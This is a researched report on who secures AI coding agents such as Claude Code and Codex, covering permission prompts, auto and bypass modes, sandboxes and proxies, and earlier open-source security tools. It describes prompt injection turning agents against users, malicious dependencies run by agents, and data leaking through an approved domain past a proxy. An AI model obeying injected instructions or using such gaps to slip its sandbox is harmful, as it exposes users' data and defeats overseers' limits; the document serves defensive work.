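# Who secures AI agents in practice: developers' own sandboxes, product defaults and the division of responsibility

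## What containing an agent means and who can do it

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. A chatbot replies to a report of a failing program with advice, while a coding agent can open the files, edit them, run the tests and try again. Agents work with somebody's files, accounts and network connection, so a misunderstanding or a successful attack can delete data, expose a password or alter a live system. Containment means any technical limit on what an agent can read, change or contact, whatever the model attempts.

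The word "agent" has no settled definition, as Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, acknowledged in a 9 March filing to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic's working description covers systems that decide what actions to take and then take them, using outside tools on a user's behalf. Raschka, an independent author, describes much the same thing in *Components of A Coding Agent* as a loop that combines a model with tools, memory and feedback from its surroundings.

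### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, handles a request. A program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command to list the files in a folder. The program executes the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

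The model produces text. The program around it, called the harness, passes it information, runs its tool calls and keeps it working until the task ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one such harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that on a developer's laptop, Claude Code can run any command the developer could run. A limit can therefore go either in the harness, between the model's request and its execution, or in the machine, where it applies to the command once it is running.

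An agent may use tools from outside its harness as well as built-in ones, and a limit on the built-in tools may not cover the outside ones. Many outside tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and donated in late 2025 to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

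### Four layers, and why the outer ones matter

In its NIST filing, Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools it can use, the harness, and the environment where its actions run. Anthropic argues that most security evaluation concentrates on the model, although the harness and the environment determine how much damage a failure does.

The failure Anthropic has in mind is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the agent against its user's wishes. The model has no reliable way to tell these instructions from legitimate material. If it follows them in a tight sandbox with a few narrow tools, it can do little damage, but the same mistake with broad access to files and a store of passwords may give the attacker everything. Anthropic therefore wants organisations to ask how much damage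 a successful attack could do, as well as whether one can succeed.

The reasoning also applies to failures without an attacker. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to delete the past month's emails and the emails from one sender. The agent deletes every message that fits either description, although the user meant only those that fit both. Nothing malfunctions and the agent stays within its permissions, but a limit on bulk deletion would still help.

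The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) makes nearly the same argument with nearly the same example. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body, so this is hardly independent support, and neither document measures the effect. The argument is persuasive mainly as logic, and the Forum's own discussion shows its limit. An email assistant has to read private mail, read messages from strangers and send replies. An attacker can misuse those abilities, and no boundary that leaves all of them intact will prevent that. Containment then means removing or narrowing one of them, for instance by allowing replies only to approved recipients, which makes the assistant less useful.

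Anthropic also has a stake in whether the emphasis is on the model or the environment, because it trains the model while its customers often run the environment. The filing does accept that model developers need to work on resisting attacks.

### The controls themselves

The most familiar control is the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's example is `npm test`, a command that runs a project's tests. Claude Code displays the command and offers four answers: yes, yes without asking again for commands of that form, yes with a switch to a different mode, and no. The second answer saves an allow-rule, a setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. This rule applies to every future session in the same project. The harness enforces these rules, so a model influenced by a prompt injection cannot override them.

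An approval prompt protects users only if they read it. Anthropic warns of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more prompts. The Frontier Model Forum says that prompts people click through might create an illusion of oversight.

One response is to have a model allow or block the agent's proposed actions in place of the user. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in it, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The actions the reviewing model blocks include running freshly downloaded code and sending sensitive data to outside addresses. Simple reads and most edits inside the project folder skip the review. Anthropic cautions that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Users can also choose a bypass mode, which removes almost all review and lets the agent act without permission prompts. Anthropic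 advises using it only on isolated machines where the agent cannot cause damage.

A sandbox is a restricted environment, enforced by the operating system, a container or a virtual machine, in which an agent's commands run. With prompts and reviewers, approval depends on what a command appears to do, whereas a sandbox limits what the command can reach once it has started. The Frontier Model Forum calls sandbox controls deterministic and review probabilistic, since a reviewer catches some attacks and misses others.

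Whether any of this applies on a particular machine depends heavily on the product's default settings. Anthropic leaves the command sandbox in Claude Code off by default. If a user turns it on and it cannot start, commands run without it unless someone has chosen a stricter setting. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that the Codex sandbox is on by default, with no network access and with writing limited to the project folder and temporary directories.

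### Who can add a limit

Six kinds of party can add one:

- A lab trains the model, and can train it to resist hidden instructions or run classifiers that flag attacks.
- A vendor sells or distributes the agent product. It writes the harness and picks the defaults.
- A cloud platform hosts the models or the machines on which agents run, and can isolate one customer's agent from everything else.
- A deployer runs the agent on its own systems or data. An employer, for example, can issue narrow credentials and push settings to every laptop.
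- An individual user answers prompts, saves allow-rules and changes modes.
- An independent tool author writes software that others wrap around an agent. On Linux, both Claude Code and Codex build their sandboxes on bubblewrap, an open-source tool that neither company wrote.

One company can hold several of these positions. OpenAI trains the models behind Codex, sells Codex, hosts a cloud version of it in containers and uses it internally. For internal use, OpenAI requires staff to keep the sandbox on and does not allow open-ended outbound connections, according to its *Running Codex safely*.

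A deployer's control also has gaps. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing*, a guide from its IT department, notes that users cannot override an administrator's rule denying Claude's file tools access to a path, but they can widen what sandboxed commands may read. Anthropic offers administrators another setting that closes this gap, but they have to know about it and switch it on.

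Discussions of agent security often conflate who can set a control, whom the guidance tells to set it, and who actually sets it. These differ for Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic could ship it switched on, a user can turn it on with one command, and an administrator can enforce it across an organisation. The Frontier Model Forum lists sandboxing among the practices that deployers "can draw on", which is closer to a suggestion than a duty. If nobody changes the setting on a laptop, the sandbox stays off. Some deployers do act. The software firm makandra, for example, calls the sandbox's default configuration "fairly relaxed" in *Claude Code Sandbox* and has separate notes on restricting it. Neither the product's manual nor the industry guidance shows how many other firms have done the same.

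### One dependency, one laptop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on a laptop to update a dependency, a package of other people's code that a JavaScript project relies on. The agent writes the new version number into the manifest, the file that lists the project's packages. It then runs `npm install` to download the package from a public registry, runs the tests, and pushes the change to the team's shared repository. Suppose also that an attacker has taken over the package and published a malicious version that morning.

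Until the summer of 2026, installing a package with npm could be enough to run its code with the developer's own access, because the package manager automatically ran any installation scripts the package contained. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that scripts from dependencies would run only if the project had approved them, and the new default arrived with GitHub's July release. A rival package manager, pnpm, had made the same change in January 2025, according to registry dates checked by the blogger Robert. pnpm now also ignores versions less than a day old.

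| Control | Who sets it | If nobody has set it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period for new releases | pnpm's maintainers, by default; otherwise the developer | The agent can install a version published minutes ago |
| Check on the install command | The developer, through a prompt or allow-rule; the vendor, through an automated reviewer | The command runs at once, as in bypass mode |
| Block on installation scripts | npm's maintainers, since version 12 | The package's scripts run during installation |
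| Sandbox around commands | OpenAI by default in Codex; the developer or an administrator in Claude Code | The package's code has the developer's full access |
| Limit on reading credentials | The developer or an administrator | The package's code can read keys and passwords on the laptop |
| Scope of those credentials | The employer or service that issues them | A stolen key opens everything the developer can open |
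| Protection of the main branch | The administrator of the shared repository | The agent can push the change straight to the team's main code |

By default, Claude Code starts in auto mode with the sandbox off. The automated reviewer's default rules allow the agent to install packages declared in the manifest, and the agent has just declared this one, so the install would probably go through. Version 12 of npm then holds back the installation scripts, but the package's code still runs when the tests load it, with the developer's access to files and the network. Auto mode also lets the agent push to the main branch unless the repository's protection rules forbid it. Claude Code can later reverse its edits to local files, but it can't undo a change on a remote system or retrieve a password that has left the laptop.

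In its default state, Codex stops and asks the developer before the download, because the download needs network access. If the developer agrees, the malicious version still arrives, but the tests run inside the sandbox with the network off, so the code has no direct way to send out what it finds.

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox narrows the difference without removing it. Commands can then write only to the project and a few other folders, and can contact only approved domains. By default, though, they can still read most of the computer. The developer's blog Arrange Act Assert singles out this gap because a package script could read credentials. Anthropic adds that approving a broad domain such as github.com can allow data to be stolen.

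Using an agent can even remove a control. According to GitHub, Dependabot, its service for proposing updates, now waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. A developer who asks an agent for the same update does not get that delay. In the Claude Code case, then, the working protections came from Anthropic, npm's maintainers and perhaps whoever configured the repository, and the developer contributed none of them.

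### Kinds of evidence

Product manuals show what a control does and who can set it. Learning who actually sets it requires other sources. Code and release records show who built a sandbox and when, but not whether anyone turned it on. Usage logs can show that, but vendors hold most of them. Experiments test whether people or automated reviewers catch dangerous actions, under conditions the experimenters arrange. Interviews and surveys reveal people's reasons, though people describe their own habits imperfectly.

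Frameworks, contracts and laws set out what each party is supposed to do. Vulnerability reports show disagreements over who must fix a flaw, and incident reports show which controls were in place when harm occurred, but both cover only cases that somebody found and disclosed. The history of earlier security tools and cloud computing offers precedents, but they may not apply to agents.

Much of the best data comes from companies that sell agents, and their figures are hard to interpret without details of how they were produced. In its filing, Anthropic reports that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest. The filing does not give the number of sessions or explain how complexity was graded, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments. Anthropic also cites productivity gains of roughly two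 to three times from research on its own operations, while arguing that agents need meaningful independence. Both figures may be sound, but to judge them a reader needs to know whose work the company measured, over what period, against what comparison, and who did the scoring.

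## Historical record: who built and paid for earlier open-source security tools

Claude Code and Codex both use Bubblewrap to build their Linux sandboxes. It is one of many open-source security tools that large companies rely on but did not write. Some earlier tools have good records of who maintained them, who paid for them and whom they protected. The figures for OpenSSL, Let's Encrypt and Linux's confinement systems are better than most.

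These cases are well documented partly because they became famous, OpenSSL through a disaster and Let's Encrypt through success. They can show that an arrangement is workable and how it came about, but not how often volunteer tools succeed, since tools that nobody adopted leave little data. Documented failures include several rivals of Let's Encrypt and an encryption program whose developers abandoned it.

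### OpenSSL before Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that programs use to encrypt their connections, such as those between a website and a visitor's browser. On 7 April 2014 the project disclosed a flaw known as Heartbleed. An attacker could send a short test message and claim it was much longer. OpenSSL would reply with as many bytes as claimed, filling the gap with whatever lay next to the message in memory, which could include passwords and private keys. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that the flaw exposed 24–55% of popular encrypted websites. OpenSSL was also the default encryption library on Android, which shipped on more than a billion devices that year.

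Accounts differ slightly on how many people maintained this code full-time. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* counted 11 developers, only one of whom worked full-time for the OpenSSL Software Foundation, the body that handled the project's contracts. Walden counts no full-time developers. A post by Steve Marquess, the foundation's fundraiser, which Zeus News republished, probably explains the difference. The developer Stephen Henson had no other regular job, but lived on contract work that the foundation sold to individual customers.

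The foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and charged $250 an hour for consulting. Its gross revenue had never passed $1 million in a year. Marquess had about $100,000 of signed contracts waiting because no qualified developer was free to do the work.

Those contracts did little for maintenance. Customers paid for a new feature, a version for their own system or a government certification, but almost never for code review or security. US Department of Defense agencies had supported certification for a decade, but Marquess thought this did nothing for the software's overall quality. The backlog of open issues had grown to almost 1,500, according to Walden. Before the foundation existed, Marquess had learned that Henson earned less than a fifth of what Marquess made as a consultant on a US military programme.

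Marquess's post also asked companies for money, so it is not a neutral account. But some of the facts in it complicate the idea that a lack of money caused the bug. The programmer who wrote the faulty code had co-written the relevant standard, and the OpenSSL team had reviewed the code. A bigger team might have caught the mistake, but large, well-funded companies and governments also had the chance, and they used the code for two years without reporting a problem.

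### What changed at OpenSSL

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects for the technology industry, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative on 24 April 2014. The initiative planned to fund fellowships so that key developers could work full-time on critical projects, according to the foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response*. Threatpost listed Google, Microsoft, IBM, Facebook and Amazon among the backers. InternetNews' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) reported that the fund stood at $5.4 million by 30 May.

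The Initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit, and donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the project had grown from two main developers to fifteen members and four full-time funded developers. It also held its first face-to-face meeting, where members drafted the project's first release strategy and security policy.

Walden measured the effect by fitting one trend to the months before Heartbleed and another to the months after, then estimating the jump between them. Developers recorded about 46 code changes, or commits, a month before Heartbleed, and the monthly number then jumped by about 122. The number of people contributing code rose from 51 in the sixteen years before Heartbleed to 554 in the following five and a half, although about 60% of the newer contributors made only one change. Between 2014 and 2016 the project found and fixed 91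 vulnerabilities, only five of them in code written after Heartbleed, which suggests that earlier counts were low mainly because few people were looking.

It is harder to tell how much of this change was due to the funding. Around the same time, OpenSSL received worldwide publicity and moved its development to GitHub, and Google and the OpenBSD project each started a rival version of the library. Walden's method can show when a change happened but not how much each cause contributed, and only one developer agreed to an interview. The audit found two flaws that might have let attackers run code, but only one of OpenSSL's published vulnerability reports credits the auditors. Sixteen of the reports name the technique used to find the flaw, and all sixteen name fuzz testing, in which a program feeds the software large amounts of malformed input.

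OpenSSL now supports itself differently. In a press release, the OpenSSL Corporation (2026) reported that it had grown to 21 staff in 2025, nearly double its earlier size, and that all its revenue came from commercial support contracts. It also reported that its staff wrote more than two-thirds of the project-funded contributions to the library. By the company's own account, this workforce is very different from the one Marquess was trying to pay.

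### The xz backdoor

Smaller projects often had no such rescue. xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux distributions include, depended mainly on one volunteer, Lasse Collin. In June 2022 Collin told the project's mailing list that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Several accounts, which researchers widely suspect were false identities, had been complaining about slow progress and pressing him to share control. Meanwhile, a contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful patches, and gradually took over much of the work, including the releases.

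In February and March 2024 Jia Tan published two versions of xz containing a backdoor. On some systems it would have let the attacker run commands through OpenSSH, the standard remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins had become slightly slower, traced the delay to xz and published the finding on 29 March. Most stable distributions had not yet adopted the backdoored versions.

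Collin's exhaustion helped the attacker, but a salary might not have stopped the attack, because a paid maintainer may also want help and accept it from a patient impostor. A second trusted reviewer is a more direct defence, and OpenSSL has required two approvals for every code submission since 2017. A second reviewer might still have missed this backdoor, because part of it was only in the release files and not in the public repository that reviewers would normally read.

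### Let's Encrypt

To offer an encrypted HTTPS connection, a website needs a certificate, a signed file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right site. *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, reports that in mid-2015 the five largest paid providers charged an average of $178 a year to cover one domain, and that installation often took an administrator more than an hour. The University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, had been working together on a free, automatic alternative, as had a separate group at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The two groups joined forces in May 2013 and formed a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), which opened the Let's Encrypt service to the public in December 2015.

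Their protocol, ACME, replaces manual checks with a test that software can complete alone. In its most common form, a program on the web server requests a certificate for a domain, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random token. The program places the token at an agreed address on the site, and Let's Encrypt fetches it to confirm that the requester controls the site. The server can repeat the exchange before each certificate expires, so nobody has to remember to renew it.

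HTTPS use then rose quickly. ISRG (2019) put the worldwide share of page loads over HTTPS at 39% in December 2015 and above 80% four years later. SecurityWeek gives a figure of 58% in June 2017. According to ISRG's *10 years* (2025), the global share has stayed around 80% since, with the United States close to 95%. *10 years* puts the starting share below 30%, so the size of the rise depends on which ISRG publication one uses.

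Let's Encrypt's direct part in the rise was smaller than these numbers might suggest. Aas and colleagues found that its certificates protected only 3.6% of the new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox Beta, a test version of the browser, up from 0.44% in March 2017. That is a gain of about three percentage points, over a period when HTTPS page loads grew by more than twenty. Connections and page loads are different units, but most traffic goes to large sites, which mostly obtained certificates elsewhere. Browser makers also applied pressure. Sophos' *Let's Encrypt issues one billionth free certificate* points to Mozilla's practice of shaming pages without HTTPS. ISRG (2025) does not claim all the credit in its annual report either.

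Let's Encrypt made more difference to small sites, most of which had not used HTTPS before, and it often reached them through an intermediary. Certbot, the client program that EFF built for people who run their own servers, accounted for half of the internet addresses requesting certificates but only 16% of the certificates. About half of all domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate got it through cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies use. Around 200 hosting providers had built the service into their products, and many of their customers received HTTPS without asking for it. But the largest providers that gave certificates to every customer accounted for only 34% of the domain names, so many site owners or administrators did choose to use the service.

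Other attempts to provide free authentication for servers were not widely adopted. DANE, a standard published in 2012, lets sites vouch for themselves through the domain name system, but no major browser had adopted it by 2019. Website operators gained nothing from DANE until browsers supported it, and browser makers had little reason to support it while no sites used it. Aas and colleagues describe the same problem with Sovereign Keys and think it would also hold back newer blockchain-based schemes. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem because IdenTrust, an established certificate company, vouched for its certificates, so existing browsers accepted them from the first day.

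Let's Encrypt has been cheap to run for its size, but it has never been a spare-time project. Akamai, Cisco, EFF and Mozilla were the first to commit money, in late 2014. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), which runs the service, had 13 full-time staff by May 2019. It spent about $3 million in 2018, when corporate sponsors supplied 83% of its funding and individuals 3%. ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group* lists revenue of $9.56 million and expenses of $7.93 million for 2024, which also cover ISRG's other projects. ISRG's unaudited accounts for the first ten months of 2025 show 40% of income from sponsorships, 24% from grants and 23% from contributions. By then, Let's Encrypt served 762 million websites.

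### SELinux and sandboxes that users never configure

SELinux is a security control in the Linux kernel that enforces central rules about which files and network ports each program may use. In enforcing mode it blocks violations, while in permissive mode it only records them. An installation test for Fedora, a widely used Linux distribution, requires a new system to start in enforcing mode. Administrators can still switch SELinux off, and it has long had a reputation as something experienced people disable.

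SELinux appears to be enabled more often than its reputation suggests, but the measurements are weak. In 2010 one developer wrote to a Fedora mailing list that nobody they knew enabled it. Sundaram (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, replied that it was enabled on 68.9% of machines in Smolt, Fedora's hardware survey.

Two years earlier, the same survey had produced a much lower figure. In *SELinux smolt stats*, Morris (2008) reported that SELinux was enabled on 162,262 of 347,347 machines, or 46.7%. But the survey had covered SELinux only since Fedora 8, and Morris counted 136,719 machines on versions that should have reported its status. That is fewer than the number recorded as enabled, so something was wrong with the data. The next day Morris reported a figure of 94% for Fedora 8 alone and added, "It's not clear to me what these numbers really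 mean".

If the 94% is roughly right, nearly everyone in the survey who received SELinux switched on left it that way. But Morris confirmed that "enabled" did not imply enforcing, so some of those machines may have blocked nothing. Nemoy (2008), in the same *SELinux smolt stats* discussion, also put the survey's coverage at only about 10% of Fedora use, and Farris, in *SELinux removed from desktop cd spin?*, accepted another member's point that it missed most automated installations. Professional administrators, who have a reputation for turning SELinux off, tend to install systems that way, so the survey can't be used to test that reputation.

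Browsers avoid the problem by leaving the user almost nothing to configure. The browser's developers write the sandbox, enable it by default and adjust it when a website breaks. Flatpak, a system for distributing Linux desktop applications, does something similar by running each application inside bubblewrap. The person who packages the application declares what it may reach, and the user gets those limits at installation. The protection depends on that declaration, which can be broad enough to include all of the user's files.

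Few programs restrict themselves in this way. For *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, Alhindi and Hallett (2024) downloaded the source code of nearly every package in four open-source operating systems between April and August 2023 and searched it for calls to the systems' sandboxing functions. One of these, Seccomp, limits the requests a program can make to the Linux kernel.

| Operating system | Packages examined | Use a sandbox function directly | Depend on a package that does |
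|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 11 | 59,893 | 406 (0.68%) | 10,164 (17%) |
| Fedora 37 | 63,706 | 396 (0.62%) | 23,747 (37%) |
| OpenBSD 7.3 | 7,700 | 114 (1.48%) | 1,903 (25%) |
| FreeBSD 13.2 | 30,763 | 43 (0.14%) | 13,900 (45%) |

Across all four systems, about 0.6% of packages sandboxed themselves. The larger numbers in the last column are generous because they include packages that use a sandboxed program for only one minor task. Package counts are also a poor guide to how many people are protected. Debian's total includes 97 packages that are all versions of Firefox, while a single browser sandbox protects everyone who uses that browser. The search also doesn't detect limits that SELinux or Flatpak applies from outside a program.

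Writing a sandbox takes specialist skill. Around four-fifths of the Linux packages that used Seccomp checked the details of each request as well as listing which requests were permitted. In Debian, most used a low-level language resembling assembly code for these filters instead of the simpler library. Landlock, a newer Linux mechanism for restricting access to files, appeared only in tests and a sample program. OpenBSD has the highest share and the simplest interface, but its developers also care unusually strongly about security, so the simplicity may not be the reason. *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025) notes that earlier reviews considered the usability of sandboxing under-researched.

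### Four paths for a volunteer tool

A platform can build the tool into its own product. Android and Chrome use BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, and hosting companies similarly built in the client software for Let's Encrypt. A recent example is sudo-rs, a safer rewrite of the program that gives Linux users temporary administrator powers. ISRG and its partners began planning the work in 2022, and Ubuntu, a popular Linux distribution, included it in release 25.10. Building a tool into a platform reaches the most people because they don't need to know it exists. It also lets the platform's owner decide which version they get and how strict it is.

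Foundation funding keeps a tool independent, but someone has to go on raising the money. ISRG acknowledges in its retrospective that the people who should be supporting a service may take it for granted if it is designed to need no attention. Governments have also begun to contribute. According to ISRG, the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, gave Let's Encrypt €1 million for work on post-quantum readiness.

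A project that sells its tool, or support for it, gets its income from customers who depend on the tool. OpenSSL relies on such sales today, but its earlier history shows that paying customers can leave basic maintenance unfunded. After Heartbleed, a software developer proposed a simpler arrangement in ACM Queue, in which programmers invoice companies directly. The developer estimated that a dozen companies worldwide could keep one top programmer on a project full-time. The developer had already worked this way for the FreeBSD and Varnish communities, so the arrangement can work, at least for someone with a strong reputation and willing clients.

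Abandoned projects are the hardest to study. In May 2014, the anonymous developers of the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt posted a notice on its website warning that it might contain unfixed security problems and saying that development had ended. Existing copies still worked, so users who missed the notice could keep relying on software that nobody was repairing. Other programmers had released VeraCrypt, based on the same code, in 2013, and they continued to develop it. Systrace, an early tool for restricting which operating system functions a program could use, is also defunct, but according to Alhindi and Hallett it inspired Seccomp, which Firefox and several hundred other Linux packages now use.

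## Code and release records: sandboxes that developers built for agents

Some developers who wanted tighter limits on coding agents wrote their own sandboxes, often starting with a short script. They published the code, so anyone can check which files and connections each sandbox allows. Release notes give the date of each change and sometimes the reason.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives an example of how a command can mislead the person approving it. An agent could run `make`, a standard command for building software, and a script buried in the build could leak the user's private key. The permission prompt would show the command but not the script. Filtering commands by their text has a similar weakness, because blocking the usual delete command does not stop a Python program from deleting the same files.

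The developers who built sandboxes were also tired of approval prompts. *Sandboxing AI agents in Linux* presents a script that runs Claude Code in bypass mode inside a sandbox, written by a developer who found its constant questions annoying. Another developer observes in AkitaOnRails' *AI Agents* (2026) that everyone eventually gets lazy and lets the agent run anything.

### How a Linux sandbox works

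Programs reach files, devices and the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A Linux sandbox has the kernel apply stricter rules to one program and every program it starts.

Bubblewrap provides most of the sandbox's isolation. It starts the agent in new namespaces, which give a program a private version of a resource that programs on the machine normally share. In a new process namespace, the agent sees only the processes inside the sandbox. In a new mount namespace, it begins with an empty file system, and bubblewrap mounts chosen folders, either read-only or with write access. Commands in the sandbox behave as though all other folders did not exist.

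AkitaOnRails' *ai-jail* (2026) explains the choice of bubblewrap over several alternatives. Bubblewrap runs without administrator rights, every major Linux distribution packages it, and it has already been tested in millions of Flatpak installations. But recent versions of Ubuntu and Debian stop ordinary users from creating the namespaces it needs. The documentation for ai-jail, the tool that grew out of AkitaOnRails' script, suggests either lifting that restriction for the whole machine or exempting only bubblewrap, both of which weaken an existing protection so that the sandbox can run.

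Landlock adds a second check on files. A program gives the kernel a list of folders it may use, and the kernel enforces that list for the program and anything it launches. The check does not depend on the mounts, so it can still help if the mount setup is wrong. ai-jail runs without Landlock on kernels too old to support it.

ai-jail also uses seccomp to block about 30 dangerous requests to the kernel, known as system calls, such as the one that loads new code into it. A seccomp filter can read the numbers in a request but not a file path, so it cannot allow one file and refuse another. That job falls to the mounts and Landlock.

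### Seatbelt on macOS

On a Mac, most of these tools use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. The tool writes a set of rules about file and network access, called a profile, and starts the agent under it with the `sandbox-exec` command. The rules also apply to every program the agent launches.

The results on a Mac differ from those on Linux. According to AkitaOnRails, ai-jail's Mac profile in March 2026 let the agent read most of the disk except for listed sensitive folders, and write only to the project, the agents' own folders and a temporary folder. Somebody therefore has to list every folder worth hiding. wshoffner.dev's *The Blackwall Between Your AI Agent and Your Filesystem*, a review of a tool called Greywall, notes that Seatbelt can allow a folder and still deny one file inside it. Landlock can only grant access, so a program with write access to a folder can write to everything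 in it.

Apple deprecated `sandbox-exec` in 2016, so it discourages new use of the command and could remove it. Chrome still relies on Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox that the command uses. This makes a sudden removal less likely but doesn't guarantee independent developers that the command will remain available.

### Network proxies and hidden credentials

A sandbox can block all network access, but most agents have to contact a model on somebody else's servers, and many tasks involve downloading packages. Greywall blocks all network access except through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to domains on an approved list.

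Approving even one specific domain can let data out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes a case in which data left through an approved connection to Anthropic's own service and ended up in someone else's account. The proxy had checked the destination and correctly found it on the approved list. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as granting access to every function available there, and its proxy accepts only requests that carry the current session's token.

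A proxy can also keep passwords and keys away from the agent. *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”* (Willison, 2026) describes how the software company Deno did this in a hosted sandbox released in February. The setting that would normally hold a secret key contains a meaningless placeholder. When a program in the sandbox sends a request to an approved address, the proxy swaps in the real key. Malicious code can copy the placeholder but cannot use it anywhere else.

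Cloudflare's own sandbox service injects credentials in a similar way. In November, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three sandbox servers with the same feature, which developers can connect to Claude Code or Codex. wal.sh's *Agent Sandbox Architectures* rates secrets as the most serious risk because a stolen long-lived credential keeps working after the sandbox is gone. The placeholder prevents that theft, but the agent can still misuse the key through the proxy, for example by deleting a database if the key permits it and the database's address is on the list.

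### One configuration, line by line

AkitaOnRails' January post begins with a single bubblewrap command that starts a shell, from which the developer then launches an agent.

| Part of the command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--ro-bind /usr /usr`, and the same for three other system folders | The agent can use installed programs but cannot alter them |
| `--dev /dev` and `--proc /proc` | Programs get the basic device files and process information they need |
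| `--bind $(pwd) $(pwd)` | The agent can read and change the current project folder |
| `--unshare-all` | The shell starts in new namespaces, including a separate network |
| `--share-net` | The machine's ordinary network connection comes back |

The sandbox does not mount the user's home folder. AkitaOnRails tried to delete a file there from inside the sandbox and could not even list the folder's contents. The command also protects other projects and the operating system's files. In the earlier example of a malicious package, the package's code would still run during the tests but could not read login keys or cloud passwords from the home folder.

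The agent could still read everything in the project, where developers often keep a file of passwords for the services the software uses. Because the network is open, it could send that file to any address. Bubblewrap also passes on the shell's environment variables by default, and these may include access keys. The agent can also delete or damage the project. AkitaOnRails accepts that risk because Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, can restore the files from a remote copy.

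The sandbox also gives no protection once code leaves it. A similar home-made tool, according to metallapan.se (2026), does not help if the agent writes harmful code that the developer later runs in an ordinary shell, or that an automated system runs with production passwords.

This short command is too strict for many agents, which keep their settings and login details in the home directory. AkitaOnRails therefore followed it with a script that mounted every hidden folder in that directory except five it listed as sensitive. The list covered cloud passwords and encryption keys but left out `.ssh`, so an agent in the sandbox could read the keys that developers use to log in to other machines. By March, the developer had added `.ssh` to the list.

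*Sandboxing AI agents in Linux* takes the opposite approach. Its author started with a sandbox that exposed almost nothing and added files until Claude Code worked, so a forgotten folder stays hidden. The script is tailored to one person's computer and hard-codes the path to one version of Node.js. The author also lists risks it does not address, including undiscovered kernel flaws and theft of data from the current project.

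### Containers and virtual machines

A Linux container uses many of the same kernel features as bubblewrap, but usually comes with its own set of programs in a file called an image. A virtual machine (VM) runs a separate operating system with its own kernel.

| | Bubblewrap or Seatbelt | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Shared with the host | Shared with the host | Its own |
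| Tools available to the agent | Those already on the computer | Those in the image | Those installed in the VM |
| Time to start | Milliseconds | Usually seconds | A full system has to boot |

If a sandbox shares the host's kernel, a serious kernel flaw could undermine every limit the kernel enforces. With a VM, an attacker would also have to get past the software that separates the VM from the host. ai-jail's documentation recommends a disposable VM for unknown malware.

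Developers disagree about whether ordinary coding work needs that protection. guillaumea.fr's *Sandboxing OpenCode With Bubblewrap and Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime* argues that kernel attacks are well outside the realistic threats from a coding agent, and that work exposed to them does not belong on a workstation. The developer had previously run agents on remote VMs and found that this did not solve the problem, because an agent could still wander between projects on the same VM. jedi.be's *Sandboxing AI Agents*, which summarizes an online discussion, reports a growing view among builders that containers are not enough and that small, fast-starting VMs are the better boundary.

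Anthropic uses all three approaches. In the web chat product, Claude runs code in containers with gVisor, a layer that handles many system calls itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. Claude Code uses bubblewrap or Seatbelt. Cowork, a desktop product for people who may not be programmers, uses a VM. Anthropic reasons that a developer can judge an unusual command when asked to approve it, but an office worker probably cannot and so needs a boundary that does not depend on their approval.

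At first the whole agent ran inside the VM, so Cowork became unusable if the VM failed to start. Anthropic later moved the model's control loop outside and kept code execution inside. Corporate customers complained that they could no longer monitor activity inside the VM with their security tools, because the isolation that contained the agent also blocked those tools.

### ai-jail, from script to packaged tool

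AkitaOnRails used the script, which had grown to about 170 lines, every day for two months. It ran only on Linux, and changing a folder's access meant editing the code. To make something that colleagues with Macs could install in seconds, the developer rewrote it in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent common memory errors. By version 0.8.0, the program had about 7,000 lines of code.

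| Date in 2026 | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Script | Linux only, with the network open |
| 1 March | 0.1.0 | Rust program that anyone can install as a package |
| Late April | 0.10.2 | Isolated profiles for running web browsers |
| 25 July | 1.16.0 | No access to Docker unless the user asks |
| August | 1.18.0 | No network, agent login or full set of environment variables unless the user asks |
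| Early September | 1.20.2 | Fixes for problems that users and contributors had reported |

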